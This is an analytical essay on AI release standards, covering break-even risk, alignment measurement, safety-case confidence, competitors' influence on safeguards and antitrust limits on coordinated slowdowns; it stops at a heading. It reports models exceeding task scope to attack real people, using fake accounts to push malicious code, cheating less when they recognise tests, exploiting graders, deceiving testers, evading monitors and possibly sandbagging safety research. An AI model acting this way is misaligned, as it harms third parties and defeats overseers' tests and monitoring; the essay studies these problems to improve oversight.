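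In a break-even analysis, a company works out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to change its decision, then considers whether that probability is plausible, instead of estimating the probability directly. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth then had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without further argument. Their analysis identified the claim that the collider's defenders needed to support, though it did not show that the collider was dangerous.

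The same method shows what a developer would have to argue to justify skipping six weeks of work on a known tendency to evade oversight. If the worst plausible accident would kill a million people, the developer would have to argue that the work would lower the risk by less than 6 in 100,000. If the accident could kill everyone, it would have to argue for less than 7 in a billion, which would be very hard to defend for any measure that works at all.

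With such a low threshold, a company could face an endless list of expensive and speculative demands, because almost any proposal might reduce the chance of extinction by 7 in a billion. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. By the same reasoning, a proposed safeguard should count only if there is a plausible explanation of how it would prevent a catastrophe and some evidence that it would do more good than harm. For extinction risks, the exact size of the reduction then matters less than whether the extra work makes the model safer at all, which the company has to judge from the model's observable behaviour.

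## Whether alignment can be measured well enough to apply a standard

Every standard for release depends at some point on how a model behaves in tests. These tests are useful only if the model will act in much the same way after release. Developers of the newest AI models can't be sure it will, because a model may behave differently when it is being observed.

### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

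In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic makes three linked claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without overseers noticing. Staff have seen the models misbehave, so some misalignment certainly exists, but Anthropic argues that a severe, unseen kind is unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would mitigate the harm if such a flaw did exist.

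A catastrophe would normally require all these claims to fail at once, but the argument is weaker than this suggests because one failure can make the others more likely. A model that can act covertly is also better at hiding a flaw from its testers and at getting past a monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that staff have missed a severe flaw, a 10% chance that the model can act covertly, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these chances were independent, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. If the model's covert abilities raise each of the other two chances to 50%, the risk is at least 2.5% (10% × 50% × 50%), or 25 times as high. The other two claims therefore depend partly on the claim about covert capabilities, which is the most damaging one for Anthropic to get wrong.

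In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument against the danger of sabotage partly on what staff expected before testing. They based these expectations on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. The other main support was the pre-release alignment assessment, in which staff found limited, context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous and coherent goals.

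The prior expectations are reasonable evidence as long as new models resemble old ones. If researchers struggle to build a scheming model deliberately, that is also some reason to doubt one will appear by accident, though a company's largest training runs might produce what a small research project could not. The assessment is more direct evidence, but its value depends on how well the tests work.

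Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. It rated the risk "very low" in February, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April for its Mythos Preview model, and "low" in August. In April it also said that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. "Very low" and "low" could be a factor of two apart or a factor of a hundred, so a regulator with a numerical limit could not tell whether either rating was under it. The ratings are a little more useful for Anthropic's own risk-benefit determination, which has no numerical limit.

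Anthropic is fairly open about the weaknesses of its evidence. It attributed the August rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish them. Zvi credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing alarming things, although his moderately favourable verdict assumes that it has not left out the worst.

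### Misbehaviour found in tests of something else

The disclosures that raised the rating came from tests designed to measure hacking ability, not alignment. In one of them, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

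Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate on that task could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Even 11% would be a serious failure. However, the figure doesn't carry over to other tasks, and it can't be turned into a yearly probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic also had incidents in its own testing. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This delay exposes a gap in the argument from limited covert capabilities, which depends on somebody checking what the model did. A model has no need to hide actions that nobody reviews.

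AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and asked the model about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

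Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a bad result as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model believed that nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test can do as much damage as one that is indifferent to harm.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, the dispute is over whether training improved or the models were aware of being evaluated. The same test scores fit both explanations. Better training would mean the alignment work succeeded, while awareness would mean the newer models may be no safer in use.

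### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs.

That figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, since a model can consider the possibility of a test, reject it, and carry on as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from one pre-release test, and the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. But if suspicion does change behaviour, a rate this high leaves testers with very little evidence about what the model does without it. Suppose they run 1,000 tests and see no failures. If the model was suspicious in 960 of them, only 40 give direct evidence of how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. Forty tests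 without a failure justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7.5% (3 in 40), compared with 0.3% for 1,000 such tests.

Anthropic's measurements come closer to capturing how test awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews the transcript of each audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

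cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates which way awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without this, nobody can correct the audit results. If awareness made the model more cautious, the audit understated the danger. If it made the model careless because nothing seemed to be at stake, as may have happened with Mythos 5, the audit overstated it.

A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, suggests that awareness of being tested can have a large effect on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put the model in an environment where it could cheat by taking a shortcut, then told it in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

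The result may well not hold generally, but if it did, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of almost five. The author spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and chose a change to the prompt that had looked especially telling in earlier experiments. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the grader when it attempted a different task. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a factor for correcting other test results, but it shows that one sentence in a prompt can change a result a great deal.

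OpenAI has the same difficulty. The newsletter Transformer reports that mentions of being evaluated were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Since Astra writes down less of its reasoning, the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research had early access to Astra and came to doubt how much its own tests could show.

Monitoring is getting harder too, so watching a model closely after release may not make up for poor tests. AISI has tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model's bad behaviour, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, but better able to evade monitoring in adversarial tests. *AI models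 are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a general pattern in which models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. The difficulty of monitoring weakens the evidence that models are getting safer, because fewer recorded violations could mean that monitors are missing more of them.

### What a perfect score can miss

When Astra launched, OpenAI reported results from the kind of test that a release decision might rest on. In this test, which was informed by the Hugging Face incident, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI had earlier reported a figure of 56% for Sol on simulated tasks with tempting targets, so a model's score seems to depend on the version of the test even when the model hasn't changed.

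A test of overreach checks whether a model does too much. A model could get a perfect score on it and still do poor work on certain tasks without disclosing it. A developer could check for this by giving the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other.

A model should do equally well on the same work whether it is described as safety research or capabilities research. A gap in the results therefore suggests a problem, even if testers don't know how well the model could have done. Detecting a gap takes a lot of data, though, because in any single run the model would just look as if it had failed at a hard problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes 20% of the items described as safety research and 30% of the same items described as capabilities research. A tester would need roughly 300 independent items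 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

A hidden weakness of this kind would matter most at a company that uses its models for alignment research. If a model did that research badly without anyone noticing, the tests and training for the company's next model would also be worse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished bar

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI viewed as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Failing to check back is especially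 dangerous when a model works unsupervised.

OpenAI's own tests therefore led it to give up the planned October launch of a model it had expected to be a major advance. This is about as clear a sign as outsiders could get that the company had a real standard, but it never published the threshold. Its statements named kinds of misbehaviour but gave neither the rate at which GPT-6.1 deceived its testers nor the rate OpenAI would have accepted. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders cannot tell whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or a different one.

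Releasing GPT-6.2 also required better evidence than shelving GPT-6.1, because a model can still fail a test it recognises but is less likely to. Suppose that 20% of new models are seriously misaligned, and that a test wrongly fails 5% of the others. The table compares a test that catches 70% of the misaligned models with one that catches 30%, perhaps because models have learned to recognise it.

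| Misaligned models the test catches | Chance of misalignment after a fail | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 7% |
| 30% | 60% | 16% |

Even with the worse test, a developer has good reason to hold back a model that fails. But a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 20% to 16%, which is a poor basis for a release. If the developer has trained the model on failures from the same test, a pass may be even weaker evidence, because the training may have fixed those cases without removing the tendency that caused them.

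### How confidence in a safety argument adds up

No single test could justify a release decision, so developers combine many pieces of evidence in a safety case. Someone then has to decide how much to trust the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to judging a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners should have 95% confidence in the forecast. Confidence in a safety case is likewise separate from any probability of harm the case asserts.

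In one worked example, a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks had seven components, and the conclusion held only if all seven did. Having 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. This can be checked by multiplying the seven confidences (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95) or by adding the seven doubts of 0.7%, which come to 4.9%. Adding is more cautious because the total can never understate the chance that at least one component is wrong, even if the doubts are related.

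If an argument has seven components and we are 95% confident in each, multiplying those confidences gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 65%. Yet 95% confidence would be impressive for a claim about how a model will behave, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. With thirty components at 99.3% each, multiplication gives about 81% confidence in the conclusion.

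Barrett and colleagues point out that other kinds of argument do better. If a developer has two independent arguments for the same claim, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Anthropic's chain is partly structured this way, since its safeguards are supposed to work even if its assessment of the model is mistaken. But two arguments that rely on the same audits are not independent, because a model that recognised the audits could undermine both.

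Each component also needs a probability estimate. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, so that others could repeat the process. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, because similar models may make the same mistake. The paper is more convincing about the side benefits of assigning numbers. Staff must list every doubt about the argument, and they can then work on the most important doubts first. The paper also recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

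Even if confidence could be calculated perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much is enough. Carmakers and aircraft software makers have engineering standards that match the required rigour to the level of risk. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much confidence they need. Developers can also choose between a strong claim that is hard to support, such as that the model poses no cyber risk, and a weaker one that deserves more confidence, such as that the chance of a given loss is below some percentage. A regulator would need to specify both the claim and the level of confidence, because otherwise a developer could meet a requirement for one by relaxing the other.

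A risk estimate and the level of confidence in it can each be almost meaningless without the other. If a developer claims with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10 million, the 5% chance that the claim is wrong matters far more than the claimed figure. Ord and colleagues distrusted tiny probabilities in physics for the same reason.

### Which standard suffers most

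Weak measurement is a bigger problem for a fixed limit on risk than for other standards, because the developer has to estimate all of the remaining risk. No current alignment test comes close to supporting a figure like 1 in 10 million a year. A strict limit therefore blocks every model with dangerous abilities when reviewers insist on real evidence, but very few when they accept an expert's guess.

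Applying the "reasonably practicable" test requires knowing only how much difference one safety measure makes, and some measurement errors cancel out in that comparison. Suppose an evaluation shows a model cheating 7% of the time when the true rate is 34%. If new training halves both rates, the developer correctly concludes that the training halved the problem, even though both measured rates are far too low. The comparison fails when the training also makes the model better at recognising evaluations. The measured rate might then fall from 7% to 1% while the true rate stays at 34%, and the developer would conclude that further work was not worth its cost. Measures that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as denying it a password, are much easier to judge.

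Capability thresholds are most reliable as triggers for safeguards, since a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. Breaking into a well-defended network, for example, shows that a model has the skill to do so. Failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because it may have underperformed deliberately. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer still needs evidence about its alignment, which has all the same measurement problems.

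A state-of-the-art standard is the easiest of the four to enforce at present, because an inspector can check whether a developer ran the best available audit without knowing whether the model is aligned. But someone first has to decide which audit is best, and that requires testing audits on models whose flaws are already known. Researchers can make such models by planting flaws in them, though subtly misaligned ones are difficult to produce. Anthropic cited this difficulty as reassuring. It also leaves the field short of realistic test cases, so an audit that finds every crude planted flaw may still miss a subtle natural one.

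Benchmarks based on results are worse. If a regulator required every new model to match the best score in the industry, the target on OpenAI's test of overreach would be 0%. A developer could reach it by training a model that behaves better or one that is better at recognizing the test, and the second might be easier to produce by accident. Rivals would then have to match a score that partly measures evaluation awareness.

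The state of the art can also become less effective as models get harder to monitor. A developer that uses the best monitor available would comply fully with the standard, but may understand its newest model less well than it understood the previous one.

Some of this is fixable. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, but one useful check is already possible. A developer can run its alignment tests twice, once as they are and once telling the model that it is being tested, and publish both results. Similar results would not prove much, because the model may have recognised the tests both times. But a large gap, like the one peralice found, would give a regulator reason not to accept the better score as evidence of how the model will behave in use.

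## Whether rivals' conduct may lower the bar

Suppose two companies have each finished a model that could help people make biological weapons, and the models are equally capable. Releasing either one would cause 20 expected deaths a year. Releasing both would cause no more, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can correctly say that its own release adds no deaths if its rival goes ahead. If both release their models on this reasoning, 20 people a year die on average, and neither company counts those deaths in its risk assessment.

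By contrast, a company that holds back alone gives up sales, staff and influence, while attackers and customers can go to its rival. Developers' safety policies now account for this, so how much a company demands of itself can depend on what its competitors do.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Estimating a release's marginal risk requires deciding what would exist without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 10 in 10,000 in 2021, and that ten releases by various companies each raise it by 2 in 10,000. One company made the sixth release and is now considering the tenth.

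| Baseline | Yearly chance before the release | What the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| The market after the company's own last release | 22 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Everything on the market today | 28 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| The market after a rival's expected release of an equivalent model | 30 in 10,000 | Nothing |

If the company's policy forbids any release that adds more than 5 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack, it blocks the model under the first two baselines and allows it under the last two. The chance of an attack after release is 30 in 10,000 in every row.

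Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, comparing new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing. In the example, each of the ten releases passes when the company compares it with what is on the market at the time, yet the chance of an attack triples.

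European transport regulators also use a relative standard, known by the French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works reasonably well for railways because new signals usually replace old ones, whereas a new AI model usually adds its risk to that of the models already on the market. Regulators have also accepted the risk of the existing railway, but nobody has decided that the risk from today's AI models is acceptable.

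Comparing a model with those already on the market is the right way to predict what its release will change, but a poor way to decide how much danger an industry should be allowed to impose.

### Withholding a model and fixing it

A rival's conduct is a much better reason to release a model than to leave it unfixed. Suppose a company's coding agent would cause 100 serious accidents a year, and a rival's agent is just as bad. If the company withholds its agent and every customer goes to the rival, the 100 accidents happen anyway. If the company fixes its agent before releasing it, those accidents don't happen, whatever the rival does. Even if a tenth of the customers leave for the rival during the delay and never return, the fix prevents 90 accidents a year.

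Much the same is true of the worst accidents. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined chance is 1.99%. Eliminating the risk from one model lowers the combined chance to 1%, so the work removes almost as much risk as it would if the other model didn't exist.

Misuse differs from misalignment because an attacker refused by one company can try another. A developer can therefore make a fairly good case that strict misuse safeguards achieve little while an equally capable, unguarded model is available. It can't easily make the same case about alignment work, unless it argues that delaying release would let a more careless developer take the lead.

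### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

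These conditions are better than a general right to consider competitors. OpenAI can't use the clause just because it predicts that someone else will be careless, and it can't use it secretly. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the conduct of the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 45% and still be more protective. A third company with the same clause could then do the same. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

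Rivals' conduct can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. The conditions in the adjustment clause don't apply to this judgment, so a rival's carelessness could make a safeguard look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

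### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the beginning. According to GovAI's assessment, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

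Williams and Freund explain that before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic recommends the more demanding measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3.4 describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a commitment.

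| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Absolute |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | Relative to careful rivals |
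| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay | Best practice, limited by cost |

The first two scenarios concern models that cross the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic said in November it had met. No scenario covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has made no commitment to delay where pressure to cut corners is greatest. It does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so uncertainty about them also favours going ahead.

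Anthropic has put some limits on arguing from marginal risk. If it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because of what other developers are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and explain how much the comparison mattered. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must also assess the absolute risk that remains for each threat, so readers should at least be able to see what the comparison with rivals leaves out.

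### The collective-action argument

Anthropic says it made the rewrite because the public is exposed to the combined risk from every developer's models. It argues that if one developer paused to install better safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

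A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the argument with a case in which AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Anthropic would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone, even if it found the 20% risk of disaster from its own development appalling.

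In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives another reason to stay at the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

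The commenter's calculation is sound if stopping has no other effect. But a company that stopped might persuade governments or rivals to slow down too. If a general slowdown had a 95% chance of turning out well, stopping alone would be the better choice once the chance of others following exceeded 57%. Hardly anyone would put that chance so high. However, if Anthropic is less exceptional than it thinks, and its own chance of success is 65%, the threshold falls to 14%. So a company that moderately overrates itself can wrongly conclude that a pause isn't worth trying.

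### Objections to the rewrite

Some critics call the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and critics say people made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that a voluntary pause was never among the policy's main goals. He wanted the policy to test practices that regulators could later require, build agreement about the risks, and push companies to build safeguards quickly. He regrets that the original gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, but he has seen few specific cases of people relying on it. Williams and Freund note that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that it was binding. Karnofsky's account of his intentions is believable, but people outside the company could judge the policy only by its text and what employees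 told them.

A second objection is that when one developer lowers its bar, others will lower theirs. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding comparable transparency. Critics also point out that a company can become less cautious, as a careful developer does when it matches a reckless one's pace.

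Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could no longer meet its old commitments without a pause that might last years, mainly because they implied security against state attackers. He expects that some competitors close behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity, and that in the present political climate it would only make Anthropic look alarmist. He also thinks it was a mistake to expect one clear line between safe and dangerous. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it couldn't show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause based on such evidence would have convinced few people. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts anyone can specify them in advance.

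His argument is persuasive against promising security that no company knows how to achieve, but weaker against smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed unconditionally to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have required the company to fall years behind.

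The most difficult objection is that a developer forecasting its rivals' conduct has a stake in the forecast. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It changed its commitments because of a prediction about its competitors, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed event. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to help set. Its leaders may be sincere and still find it easy to believe that their rivals would be worse. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, because each company that plans for careless rivals gives the others a reason to do the same.

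Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but later viewed it more positively. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because the second would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small. But version 3 also lets Anthropic argue from marginal risk, so the incentive remains, and the main checks on it are disclosure and the extra approvals. They concede that a pause would have been a credible warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment will not have the same effect. They also think that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had by then.

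### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

Later that year, Anthropic did delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it first wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

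Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on these decisions but opens by calling the six weeks a release delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly applies the six weeks to training. The difference matters for the release decision because Anthropic held back finished models over misuse, while alignment was a reason not to start training the next one.

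These delays support Karnofsky's claim that a company can drop a binding promise and still show restraint. They also weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay anyway, as OpenAI had with its own pause that summer. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

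Still, a few weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old commitments might require. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, it may have given up little by waiting.

### Proposals for a shared pace

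If every developer has to follow the same rule, none can use its rivals' conduct as an excuse. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed that July, described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace.

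Amodei (2026) made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. His November essay proposed five principles for American legislation, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and the overall pace of the frontier. He continues to reject a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

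Johnson describes two ways Amodei would slow development. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of more capable models until safeguards improve to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. This option is a legally binding capability threshold, so it would also need a definition of sufficient safeguards.

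Amodei's speed limit is an unusually direct measure of how competition affects a company's standards. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic is willing to wait roughly four to six times as long if its competitors must wait too.

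Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extremely capable system. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. But Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The longer waits could use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too, so if a rule applied only to American companies, the careless rivals would just be in other countries.

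On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they argue humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On that view, no amount of alignment work would be enough above a certain level of ability.

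The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* says the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A common measure would help companies tell whether their rivals were due for a check. But perplexity is a poor measure of safety. And until developers agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, each could pass the check by its own standard.

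### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may break American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* raised this problem when Altman told employees that OpenAI might seek to coordinate with other laboratories. On September 12, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that a coordinated plan might be coming soon. Amodei published his first essay that weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

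On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for an AI slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

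To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Public statements by several executives that slower would be better don't automatically amount to an agreement, since each executive may have reached that view alone. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to delay their products because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

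A company can avoid antitrust problems by slowing down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, or by following a rule passed by Congress. Sharing test methods is also easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because companies that use the same test can still compete to pass it first. Antitrust law therefore doesn't excuse a developer from doing more alignment work. Its main effect is to make it harder for developers to get assurance that their rivals will do the same.

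### The defence that someone else would have done it

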